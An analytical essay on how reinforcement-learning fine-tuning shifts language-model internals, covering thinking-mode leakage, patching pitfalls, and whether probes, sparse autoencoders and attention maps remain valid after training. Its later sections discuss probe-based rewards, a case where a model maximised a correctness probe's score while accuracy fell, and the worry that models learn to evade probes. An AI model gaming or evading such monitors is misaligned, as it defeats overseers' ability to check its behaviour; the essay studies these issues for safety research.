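There are some reasons for caution about the exact numbers:

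- Each condition has only 180 responses. With the original values restored, the trained model got 44 right using the thinking subspace and 65 using the high-variance one. Treating responses as independent, that is a difference of about 2.4 standard errors, and the researchers had chosen this comparison in advance. For the transfer, the corresponding numbers are 54 and 44, which could easily be chance.
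- The controls do not match the thinking subspace in how much of GRPO's change they contain. The thinking subspace may have a larger effect simply because more of the change is there. That would still locate the useful change, but it wouldn't show that these dimensions matter more than others for a change of a given size.
- Restoring only the single thinking direction removed 22% of the gain, the same as the high-variance control. Most of the effect needs the other seven dimensions, which $\alpha$ doesn't measure.

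Patching a subspace can also create an effect that neither model produces by itself, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 4 in the trained model and 0 in the original, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, but it is 0 in both models, so neither number can explain a difference in behaviour. Patching the original model along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ still changes its output. The difference between the models is $(4, 0)$, and its part along the diagonal is $(2, 2)$, so the patch changes the second number from 0 to 2. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a case in which patching a single direction had an effect of 46.7% on a model's preference between two answers, while patching the whole module had an effect of only about 8%.

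The thinking subspace is less exposed to this problem than directions that researchers select for their large effect, because nobody searched for dimensions that change accuracy. But the standard check, which compares the result with patching the entire hidden state, does not help here, because patching the entire state after 35 layers would turn one model into the other.

The evidence is more reassuring when a different intervention agrees with it. Liu and Honavar trained three models, including Qwen3-8B, in non-thinking mode with GRPO, supervised fine-tuning or self-distillation. They then subtracted each checkpoint's average drift along one thinking direction at one layer. In nine checkpoints that had improved while drifting towards thinking mode, this removed 42% to 79% of the gain. Two other checkpoints had got worse and drifted the opposite way. The same correction raised their accuracy,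 which generic damage to the model would not do.

One direction was enough for Liu and Honavar but not in the patching experiment. This is most likely because Liu and Honavar measured both the direction and the drift on text that each mode or checkpoint had written itself. Their correction may therefore include some of the internal difference that comes with writing a different kind of response.

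Their results also show that leakage occurs with supervised fine-tuning as well as policy gradients. About half of the gain depended on the drift after GRPO, and about 60% did after supervised fine-tuning. At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning had moved the Qwen models more than twice as far along the thinking direction as GRPO had.

### Enlarging the update

Multiplying the whole weight change by a constant tests the leakage hypothesis without having to choose a subspace. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, doubling the 8B model's update raised accuracy from 43% to 69%, and tripling it gave 72%. Larger multiples made responses run past the length limit, and accuracy fell. No multiple beat the 74% that the original model reached in thinking mode.

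The enlarged models also began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, although the prompt had already closed the block. With the tripled update, 51% of responses contained it. The original model never wrote it in 1,260 non-thinking responses, and the reward did not depend on it. Across all the enlarged models, the marker typically came 91% of the way through a response, compared with 92% in thinking mode. The researchers tried the multiples on the same 90 problems, so the best accuracy is probably slightly too high, but that can't explain the marker. It is hard to explain the marker's position unless the update pointed towards the model's existing thinking mode.

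Two of the enlarged updates again show that weight distance is a poor predictor of how much a model's function changes. The step-15 update multiplied by 7 is almost twice as large as the step-67 update multiplied by 2, but the two moved hidden states about equally far along the thinking direction (0.96 and 0.98) and gave almost the same accuracy (68% and 69%).

### The heads that carry the shift

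The empty thinking block can affect the response only through attention. In the original models, about 90% of heads give the block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads per model give it 10% or more.

The researchers blocked the response's attention to the empty block in the 5% of heads that attend to it most, which is 58 heads in the 8B model. On fixed text, this moved the original model's hidden states 0.78 of the way along the thinking direction. Blocking it in random sets of 58 heads moved them only 0.03 of the way on average. A small group of heads is therefore mostly responsible for keeping the original model in non-thinking mode.

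To see whether GRPO acts through the same heads, the researchers patched one head at a time. They ran the original model on a fixed response and replaced one head's output with the output of the same head in the trained model on the same text. In the 8B model, a single head in layer 18 reproduced 44% of the full shift. That head gives a quarter of its attention to the empty block, the second-highest share of any head in the model. The corresponding head in the 4B model reproduced 37%, and the most effective head in the smallest model reproduced 54%. At every size, the three most effective heads were all among the 5% that attend most to the block, compared with an expected number of 0.1 by chance.

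The 44% held up on 60 responses that the researchers had not used to rank the heads. It isn't a share of a fixed total, because one head's output affects what later heads receive, so their effects overlap. The effects of all the patched heads add up to 250% in the 8B model, and to −40% in the smallest model because some heads have the opposite effect.

The experiment doesn't show that GRPO reduced these heads' attention to the empty block, because a head's output depends on its values as well as its attention weights. Suppose a head gives 25% of its attention to the block, whose value is −4, and the rest to tokens whose value is 0. Its output is −1. Training could bring the output to −0.5 by halving the attention to 12.5%, or by halving the value to −2 and leaving the attention unchanged. Patching the output transfers the change in both cases.

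The change may also originate outside the head, because the head's input comes from earlier layers. The paper reports each head's attention to the block only for the original model. Patching the attention weights and the values separately would show how much of the shift comes from each.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze a model and used a policy gradient to train only vectors added to its hidden states. Training one vector per layer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3 to 42.9, nearly matching the 43.8 reached by full training.

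They then studied a vector added just before the last layer, where only one layer of attention remains. Adding the vector after that layer's attention instead kept over half of the gain. Accuracy barely changed when they also let the vector reach the queries or keys of any one head, but letting it reach the values of one particular head recovered the rest of the gain. In this case, the reward changed what a head passed on without changing its attention pattern, which is possible according to the argument about saturated heads.

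The result for Llama-3.1-8B is less clear. Bypassing the last layer's attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head explained the remainder. A vector added so late can't affect attention in any earlier layer, so these experiments don't show how much attention patterns change when training updates the whole model.

The Qwen3 study has one more result that helps to explain how a small update produces a sizeable shift. Let a module's weights be $W$ before training and $W + \Delta W$ after, and let its input on the same token be $x$ before and $x'$ after. Its output changes by

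$$W(x' - x) + \Delta W x'$$

The first term is the pretrained weights' response to a changed input, and the second is what the weight changes add directly. More than 99% of the 8B model's shift came from the first term. GRPO slightly alters the inputs to later modules, and the pretrained weights' response to those inputs produces almost all of the shift. Consistent with this, accuracy was 43.5% after deleting the part of the update that writes directly into the thinking subspace, compared with 43.1% for the full update.

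According to the paper, any small update passing through a large network would behave this way, so the result is not evidence for leakage in particular. But it fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning moved hidden states much further than the tiny change in the weights would suggest.

### What a single update does

Rewarding correct answers appears to favour thinking mode because correct responses are slightly more typical of that mode than incorrect ones. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 256 training questions and scored how much more likely the original model was to produce each response after a thinking prompt than after a non-thinking one. Within groups of five responses to the same question, correct responses ranked 3.0 percentile points higher on this score than incorrect ones.

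They then took one optimizer step from the original 8B model, using different weights on the same 2,990 responses, and measured the change in $\alpha$ on fixed text:

| Weight on each response | Change in $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Its real advantage | +0.0075 |
| Its real advantage, correct responses only | +0.0072 |
| Its real advantage, wrong responses only | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
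| The same weight for every response | +0.0006 |

All five steps were the same size because Adam's first step uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, so the differences in their effects come from the direction of the update. Weighting all responses equally amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, where the gradients should average out to almost nothing. The model moves clearly towards thinking mode only when each response is paired with its own advantage.

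The paper reports only one shuffle, and its effect is 30% as large as the real one. More shuffles would show how often the real value could arise by chance. Still, the real effect is in the same direction as the shift over the whole training run. About 75 such steps would add up to the final shift of 0.56 if each had the same effect. The tilt towards thinking is slight, but it is repeatedly in the same direction, so its effects accumulate.

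### Does text change first, or most?

The one-step test uses $\alpha$ because a single update changes the text too little to measure reliably by sampling. Suppose an update raises the share of responses containing "wait" from 50% to 51%. Making that difference equal to two standard errors would require about 20,000 responses from each version of the model. A fixed-text comparison doesn't have this sampling noise, so it can detect the internal change after a single update.

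This is a serious problem for the claim that policy gradients change text first and internals later, if at all. It doesn't show the opposite order, because the update changes token probabilities and hidden states at the same time, and the sampled text is only a noisy observation of those probabilities. A step ten times as large also moved $\alpha$ about ten times as far, as expected if the internal effect is first-order.

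Whether text changes most depends on the units. GRPO moved the hidden states 56% of the way to the original 8B model's thinking mode, measured along the thinking direction. Accuracy moved 46% of the way, response length about a third, and the number of reflective phrases only about a tenth, so by these measures the text changed less than the hidden states. But the text changed more when measured by the original model's judgments. It rated the trained model's responses as more thinking-like than its own non-thinking responses in 94% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change and genuine thinking text scores 100%. I don't think any of these scales is privileged, so the claim that text changes most needs a stated unit before anyone can test it.

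In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the original Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the GRPO-trained model's top token wherever it differed from the original's, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training (the trained model scored 19.3%). Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone produced 35% of that gain.

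The original model's computation is therefore good enough at the other 96% of positions, given the right text to continue from. The internal changes still matter, because the trained model's internal computation produces the substituted tokens. When Zhang and colleagues used the original model's top choice at the same positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The internal changes seem to matter mainly at a small number of positions, where the choice of token affects the text that follows.

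### Attention heads that enter circuits during training

*Thinking Sparks!* looks for new circuit components rather than drift along a known direction. It uses edge attribution patching, which compares a model's activations on a pair of inputs. For each connection between two components, the method multiplies the difference in the sender's output between the two inputs by a gradient at the receiver. The product estimates how much the connection contributes to the difference in the model's output. The strongest connections form the circuit. A head "emerges" if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

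The original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had 56 attention heads in its circuit for AIME problems. GRPO added 19 or 20, depending on the training data, while supervised fine-tuning added 34 and distillation from a larger reasoning model added 32. Heads that emerged during supervised fine-tuning mostly stayed. During GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The researchers interpret this as a search in which GRPO adds heads and removes those that don't help.

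The comparison varies the text as well as the model, because each input includes the beginning of an answer. For the original model, the main input uses an answer in its own style and the contrasting input uses a reasoning model's answer. For the trained model, these are swapped. A head could enter the circuit because it responds to "Okay, so I have this problem" and not to "To determine", even if no weight had changed. Running the original model on the trained model's inputs would test for this. Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate forty times higher than the main GRPO run did, which could explain why it added more heads.

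The turnover in heads may also be partly noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated circuit discovery on the same model with resampled data and found an average overlap of 0.561 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share only about 72% of their connections. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes similar instability in the variant that *Thinking Sparks!* uses. We would need to know how much turnover the method produces on a single checkpoint before interpreting the turnover as a search.

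Causal tests of some attention heads gave mixed results. Switching off about ten of the heads from supervised fine-tuning reduced every benchmark score to nearly zero. But switching off heads from a circuit for trivia questions also reduced a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores to zero on all four benchmarks, so such a collapse doesn't show that a head is specialized for reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, switching off the supposed reasoning heads raised AIME accuracy from 40.0% to 53.3%.

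One experiment scaled the outputs of the GRPO heads in the original model. Halving the outputs of heads from one run lowered AIME accuracy from 13.3% to 3.3% and raised accuracy on another mathematics benchmark from 56.0% to 63.0%. Increasing the same outputs by 30% also lowered AIME accuracy to 3.3% and raised the other score, to 60.2%. If these heads supported a particular kind of reasoning, we would expect strengthening and weakening them to have different effects. The AIME drop is equivalent to three of the 30 problems.

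Switching a head off is also an imprecise test, as the paper's appendix acknowledges, because it removes both the part of the head's output that varies with the input and the average output, which later layers may need for any task. In the paper's test on a distilled model, replacing heads' outputs with their averages lowered accuracy from about 60% to about 50% both for reasoning heads and for heads from the original model's circuit, so it did not distinguish the two groups.

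### Stronger and more varied connections

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, used a related method on four pairs of published models with about 7 billion parameters. Two pairs show the effect of GRPO, one of PPO and one of DPO. For a connection that carries output $O$ into a hidden state $H$, the score is

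$$I(O, H) = -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's average loss on the tokens of its own response. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if $O$ no longer reached $H$.

The average size of the scores mostly increased after GRPO and PPO. On a set of school mathematics problems, using text up to half the average response length, the average rose by 13% in the DeepSeek model trained with GRPO and by 20% in the Mistral model trained with PPO. The scores also became more varied and less dominated by a few extreme values. After DPO, the average size fell by 1%, and the variety of the scores changed inconsistently across datasets.

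Here too, each model processed its own text. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly with responses of similar length. This limits the effect of length and accuracy, but the responses could still differ in wording and solution method.

The scores also reflect both the strength of a signal and the model's confidence. If the probability of the next token rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while a component's output stays the same, the prediction error for that token halves, so the connection's score may halve too. A change in score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the connection carries more or less information.

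The contrast with DPO is weak evidence about training methods, because it rests on one pair of models from a different family, trained on different data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sampling from the current model strengthens and diversifies the connections. This fits the evidence that the source of the training text matters a great deal, but a proper test would require applying both methods to the same starting model.

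They trained a 3-billion-parameter model at two sampling temperatures, which control how random its responses are. At the lower temperature, the connections strengthened more and accuracy reached 51.2%, against about 36.5% at the higher one. They take this as support for the view that the stronger connections help cause the higher accuracy, but they did not remove any of those connections to see whether accuracy fell. Temperature also changes the training text, the rewards and every later update, so it could affect the connections and the accuracy separately. A direct test would weaken the strengthened connections in the trained model, or strengthen them in the original, and measure accuracy each time.

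## When internal changes affect probes, feature dictionaries and attention maps

Researchers often study a model after reinforcement learning using tools and labels from an earlier version. Changes in the model's text or weights can make those tools misleading, even when its hidden states change little on average.

### An attention map as the reason for a sentence

Suppose a vision-language model describes a street photograph with the sentence "The car has stopped because the light is red". The sentence's tokens attend strongly to the traffic light, and a researcher uses this attention map to explain why the model wrote the sentence. Before reinforcement learning, the model described the pavement instead, and its tokens attended most to the pavement. Training may have taught the model to attend more to traffic lights, or the old weights might attend to the light just as much when they process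 the new sentence. The researcher can check by running the photograph and the new sentence through the old weights. If the map is the same, training changed which sentence the model writes, and the attention changed because the sentence did.

Researchers often work out what a head does in one version of a model and assume that it does the same in the next, even though the weights have changed. Comparing attention maps on fixed text isn't enough to test this assumption, because the head's role can change while its map stays the same. Removing the head's attention to the traffic light in both versions would show whether the sentence depends on it equally in each. Hu and colleagues similarly removed attention to the evidence in their EASE experiment.

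An attention map can also miss information that reaches the answer indirectly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how language models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The prompt gives the text before the question, so the question's tokens can collect information from the text and pass it on to the answer. In two models with published checkpoints from each stage of training, Laubrock swapped hidden states between checkpoints at chosen tokens. From the middle layers upwards, swapping the states at tokens after the text transferred the change in the model's answers, but swapping the states of the text itself did not. So in the upper layers, the answer could attend very little to the text and still depend on it. The change in these models happened during supervised fine-tuning, but any transformer can route information this way.

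### A probe trained before reinforcement learning

A linear probe turns a hidden state $h$ into a score, using a vector of weights $w$ and an offset $b$:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The probe classifies the property as present if the score is above a threshold. If training changes the hidden state for a fixed text by $\delta$, the score changes by $w \cdot \delta$. A small change along $w$ can therefore move the score across the threshold, while even a large change at right angles to $w$ has no effect on the score.

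Fine-tuning can change a probe's score mainly by changing the text the model writes. In a report for a reinforcement-learning course at Stanford, a student used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions in which the user insists on a wrong answer. The reward subtracted a penalty for responses that another model judged too deferential. The judge's scores fell, but the average score along a "sycophancy" direction in the hidden states rose by 0.29. When the student ran the same responses through the original weights, the rise was 0.32, so the new weights had changed the score by only −0.03 and almost all of the shift came from the text. Without this simple check, the model would have seemed to have become more sycophantic internally. This is coursework on one model and one trait, and the shift is only about an eighth of the score's standard deviation across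 prompts.

The effect of changed weights on a probe depends on how someone uses it. Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging −1 for harmless texts and +1 for harmful ones, and the threshold is 0. The probe flags 84% of the harmful texts and 16% of the harmless ones. If training adds the same vector to every hidden state and so raises every score by 0.5, the probe flags 93% and 31%. False alarms nearly double, but the ranking of the texts doesn't change. The AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, therefore stays at 0.92. The shift wouldn't affect someone using the probe to pick the best of several responses, but someone using it to raise an alarm would need a new threshold.

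*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The test prompts included harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

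A moderate rotation lowers the AUC only slightly. If the two groups of scores are equally spread, a rotation of 30 degrees keeps 87% of the distance between them, since $\cos 30° = 0.87$. In the invented example above, that lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.89. A much larger rotation, with the cosine of 0.45 that Nabi reported between directions before and after GRPO, would lower it to 0.74.

The probes' false-alarm rate was less stable than their ranking of prompts. With the threshold at zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% in the models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The prompts were identical, so the change in weights must have caused the difference. Thresholds also transferred poorly to new text when the model stayed the same. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first set caught only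 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second.

Neither kind of successor isolates reinforcement learning. Tsatsos also tested three or four checkpoints trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone, but left them out of the main study because they had hardly changed. The average cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden states before and after training was at least 0.9998, and the old probe's AUC changed by no more than 0.002. As Tsatsos says, these checkpoints can't show whether probes still work after a large change. But the result suggests that an old probe can be reused on prompts after this kind of training. It doesn't cover probes applied to the model's own reasoning, because Tsatsos recorded only the last few tokens of each prompt.

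Other evidence on transfer is mostly favourable. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares probes that detect whether a statement is true, trained on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. When tested on the instruction-tuned model, probes trained on the base model scored 95.8%, 88.8% and 90.2% on three datasets. Probes trained on the instruction-tuned model scored 95.9%, 84.1% and 87.9%, so retraining would have raised the score by 0.1 percentage points on the first dataset and lowered it on the other two.

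In another student report for the same Stanford course, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested a probe on a model's own reasoning. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A policy gradient with an outcome reward raised the model's accuracy from 28.6% to 53.5%. A probe trained before reinforcement learning to predict whether a solution was correct had an AUC of 0.953 on the trained model, compared with 0.982 for a probe trained afterwards. The old probe ranked 4.7% of pairs of right and wrong solutions in the wrong order, more than twice the new probe's 1.8%.

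When an old probe fails on the new model, training a fresh one helps to diagnose the failure. If the old probe does badly on a fixed set of labelled texts and the fresh one does well, the information is still there but its direction has changed. If both do badly, a linear probe at that layer can no longer read the property. If both do well on those texts but badly on new responses, the responses differ from the texts the probes were trained on and need labels of their own.

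Even a probe that passes all these checks may stop predicting behaviour. In Laubrock's study, probes could distinguish human from AI text well, but the models answered poorly when asked to do so, and further training made their answers worse on average. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered badly until later training fixed their answers. In both tasks, models did not reliably act on information that a probe could read. A probe meant to forecast behaviour therefore needs testing against the new model's behaviour as well as on labelled texts.

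### A feature dictionary used on several checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder can fail in more ways than a probe because each of its thousands of features has a direction, a level of activity and a label that someone chose by looking at text.

A feature's activity can change simply because the model writes different text. If a model learns to write its solutions in ten short steps instead of four, a feature for the start of a new step will be active more often in its responses. Comparing activity on each version's own text will then suggest that training strengthened the feature, but the old weights might activate it just as often on the new solutions. Du and colleagues avoided this problem in their drift measurements by using fixed prompts. However, their token-level descriptions of what the features respond to come from generated text, so these descriptions are better evidence of what a feature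 means than of how much training changed it.

Changed weights affect how well the dictionary fits. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, analyse a simplified dictionary that keeps only the directions in which hidden states vary most. Suppose hidden states vary along two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, and the dictionary keeps the first. It misses a variance of 1. If training rotates the main direction by an angle $\theta$, the frozen dictionary misses

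$$1 + (9 - 1)\sin^2\theta$$

which is 1.06 for a rotation of 5 degrees and 1.94 for 20 degrees. A stale dictionary therefore costs little at first and much more as changes accumulate, which is a reason to repeat the check during a long run instead of relying on one early result.

The best direct evidence from reinforcement learning comes from *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained an SAE on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using ordinary web text, then froze the SAE. *SAEPO* ran the same solutions to mathematics and programming problems through the model before and after reinforcement learning. On mathematics, the cosine similarity between the hidden states and the SAE's reconstructions fell from 0.957 to 0.932 with one training method and 0.940 with another. On programming, it fell from 0.952 to 0.945 and 0.949, respectively. Of the 1,000 features most often active before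 training, 94% to 97% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues take this as support for reusing the SAE throughout training, which seems reasonable for their purpose. For interpretation, the figures are a little less comforting:

- Squaring the cosine gives roughly the share of a hidden state that the reconstruction captures. By that measure, the missing share on mathematics rose from about 8% to 12% or 13%, an increase of around 40% to 55%.
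- The list of frequent features covers 1,000 out of 65,536. A feature for something rare, such as an attempt to deceive, would probably not be on it.
- A feature can stay on the list while responding to different tokens, in which case its old label would be wrong.
- Both trained models used Zhao and colleagues' own method, which adjusts each token's advantage using the SAE's features. Without a plain GRPO run, we don't know how much of the change comes from the method.

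Studies of other kinds of training have found some of these problems. Tsatsos describes work by Kissane and colleagues, who tested how well a model predicts text when an SAE's reconstructions replace its hidden states. An SAE trained on the base Mistral 7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's prediction performance, and one trained on the chat version preserved 99.01%. But an SAE trained on the first Gemma 2B base model reconstructed the chat version's hidden states poorly. Tsatsos also cites Galichin and colleagues, who found what they call feature drift: base-model SAEs reconstructed chat models' hidden states 7% to 8% worse, and the SAEs' features remained relevant but were active in different patterns.

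An obvious remedy is to continue training the SAE on the new model. Gupte and colleagues tested this on two models that they had trained for five generations, each time on text written by the previous generation. This generational training used no reward and damaged the models badly. The smaller model, with 160 million parameters, ended with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) 2.13 times that of a control trained on real text. The results are a warning about what can happen, but ordinary reinforcement learning may cause much milder effects.

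Fine-tuning the SAE largely restored its reconstructions. In the smaller model, classifiers that used all of the features also recovered, but those that used only the few most informative features still did worse than in the control. The information was present but no longer concentrated in single features. A rotation can cause this. Suppose one feature has a strength of 1 whenever the model is about to refuse, and a second feature is inactive. If fine-tuning rotates both by 45 degrees within the same plane, each has a strength of about 0.71, ignoring signs. The reconstruction is exactly as good, but neither feature alone now means "refusal". A low reconstruction error after retraining therefore doesn't justify keeping the old labels without checking them again, for example by testing whether a single feature still picks out the same labelled passages.

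A shared SAE like the one Du and colleagues used avoids the need to match features between checkpoints. But a feature may still affect the output differently at the first and last checkpoints, and testing this requires intervening on the feature at both.

### Rewards computed from a probe

Probes can be used to supply the reward as well as to observe the model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to reduce hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Checking facts with a large model and web search is expensive, so the researchers trained probes to imitate that checker. One probe finds factual claims in a response and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, one for retractions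 and one for corrections, then score what the model wrote. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

Researchers trained Gemma 3 12B for 360 steps with a policy gradient. The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model while it processed the trained model's text. Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the checker.

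The 58% reduction in hallucinations comes only partly from reinforcement learning. The full system also monitors the response, samples 32 retractions or corrections for each flagged claim, and inserts the best one into the text. Ten percentage points of the reduction come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 35 from the effect of inserted corrections on what the model writes next, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Even without training, the original model made about 25% fewer later errors when the system inserted its corrections. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per response and the original 63.6, so the improvement did not come simply from making fewer claims.

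#### Why a frozen copy matters

Freezing the reader turns a reward based on internals back into an outcome reward. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta$ the weights in training. The reward is $R(x, y, \theta_0)$, so

$$\nabla_\theta R(x, y, \theta_0) = 0$$

and the pathwise term is exactly zero. If a change in the trained model's weights leaves its text the same, the reward stays the same as well. For example, suppose the frozen copy gives a correction a score of 0.7. The trained model's hidden states could change so that the same probe would give 0.9 if it read them instead, but the reward would still be 0.7. The only way to earn more is to write something else.

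If a probe reads the model in training rather than a frozen one, the standard by which text earns reward can shift during training. The update still lacks the pathwise term if the software treats the score as a plain number. If a change in the weights raises the score of every response to a prompt by 0.2, the average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. The change matters only if it raises some responses' scores more than others', because later updates then favour different text. Differentiating through such a probe would be a much stronger intervention, because it would push the hidden states directly towards whatever the probe scores highly.

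A frozen reader doesn't keep the trained model's internals fixed, because the score-function term can still change them. In an extra run in the student report on sycophancy, the reward also penalized the sycophancy score, computed with the original weights. After training, the average score of the model's responses had fallen by 2.01 when the original weights processed them and by 2.76 when the trained weights did. Changing the internals earned no reward, but about a quarter of the 2.76 drop came from the change in weights. In the run without this extra penalty, the weights had contributed almost nothing.

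Freezing the probe also preserves its mistakes, so the model can still earn reward for text that the probe scores incorrectly. That is presumably why Prasad and colleagues included separate ratings for legibility and relevance.

#### Whether Goodfire's probes still worked

Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes worked on the trained model's hidden states. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 retractions or corrections, once with hidden states from the original model and once with those from the trained one. The share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same, so a developer can run the system without also keeping the original model in memory.

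The result is useful, but it comes from one random seed and one kind of use, choosing the best of 32. That choice depends only on the ranking, so the test would not detect a shift that affected every score equally. The probes that detect false claims do depend on a threshold. On the trained model's text and hidden states, 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% to 61% of the false ones. These figures don't show whether training made the probes worse without the same figures for the original model in the same setting.

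Goodfire's experiment shows that the indirect changes to representations from 360 steps of training were either too small to spoil the ranking or in directions that didn't affect it. It can't support the conclusion in the company's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations", because a frozen reader gives no reward for changing representations. The summary also calls probe transfer a first data point, which seems fairer.

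#### When the reader follows the model

Yeung and Ramaswamy rewarded their Countdown model with the score of its correctness probe instead of the true result. The probe had an AUC of 0.98 on ordinary solutions but was a very bad training target. When they started from the model already trained with an outcome reward, the probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps, while the share of correct solutions fell from 57% to 32%. Their reader was only partly frozen, because they reloaded it from the latest checkpoint in each round. A fully frozen reader might have done just as badly, since the model could still have learned to write text that the probe overrated.

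Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether training had increased the rewarded direction's effect on the model's answers. They added the direction to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy when they added a random direction instead. Before training on the probe, the difference was between −0.07 and +0.02, depending on how strongly they added the direction. Afterwards it reached +0.083 at one strength. A second direction, which also predicted correctness but was not rewarded, gave −0.015. They conclude that optimization turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controls it.

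If so, the meaning of a probe can change even when its direction does not. But the evidence is weak. At the strength that gave the +0.083 difference, adding the rewarded direction raised accuracy only from 23.7% to 25.3%. Most of the difference came from the random direction, which lowered accuracy to 17.0%. At double the strength, the difference was −0.052. The first test used only 97 partial solutions, few enough that chance could produce differences of this size. The students did not repeat the test in their larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model.

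### Should developers train on internals at all?

Many people who work on AI safety object to any use of a model's internals in training, because a probe that is never used in training can serve as an independent test of whether the model has learned to behave well. If a developer trains on the probe's readings and the warning signs disappear, the developer can't easily tell whether the model has improved or the probe has stopped working.

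The forum post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* accepts that this is a serious worry but argues that it doesn't justify avoiding the research. Developers already optimize imperfect measures of good behaviour, and some goals may be easier to specify using model internals, such as the goal that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. The author also expects gradient descent to take the easiest route, which would mean a probe only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. The author adds that nobody has yet shown internals to be a dependable test set, so there may be less to lose by training on them than critics assume.

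The post's author worries more about retraining a probe regularly during the run than about keeping one frozen, because repeated retraining pressures the model to become hard to probe in general. With a frozen probe, a developer can probably train a new one afterwards. One commenter doubts that retraining is so much worse, arguing that if the model's representations have shifted once in a way a new linear probe can follow, they may shift that way again.

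Critics in the comments worry most about incentives. One expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to work unless someone has already proved that it hides problems, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Another suspects that a scalar reward could be worse than differentiating through a probe, because the model might learn something that defeats many probes instead of one. A third commenter points out that a reward model is nearly a probe on the final hidden state, and that years of using reward models have done no obvious harm to interpretability. However, that precedent mainly supports frozen readers, because a reward model is normally a separate network that doesn't change as the model trains.

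Another forum post draws the same distinction. Its author accepts the objection for language models but looks for a design that avoids it, using human compassion as an example. A person's brain can respond to the belief that a friend is suffering, but the resulting reward mostly changes what the person wants and does not directly rewrite the belief. The author doesn't regard this separation as a guarantee, because a policy gradient would still reinforce any behaviour that scored well.

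The evidence so far can't settle the matter, partly because ordinary training also changes the representations these tools measure. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that representations drifted during reinforcement learning even without a detector penalty. Its theoretical analysis finds that policy gradients do not directly reward such drift. So if a probe fails after a training run that used it in the reward, the developer needs a control run without the probe in the reward to tell whether that use caused the failure.

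A fuller experiment would train the same model with a reward from a frozen probe, with a reward from a live one and with no probe reward. Researchers would then use the same labelled texts to test the original probe, a fresh probe trained on each model and a third that played no part in training. If the fresh probes worked equally well on all three models, the case for a strict ban would be much weaker. If they failed only on the model trained with the live probe, developers would have a clear reason to freeze the probe.
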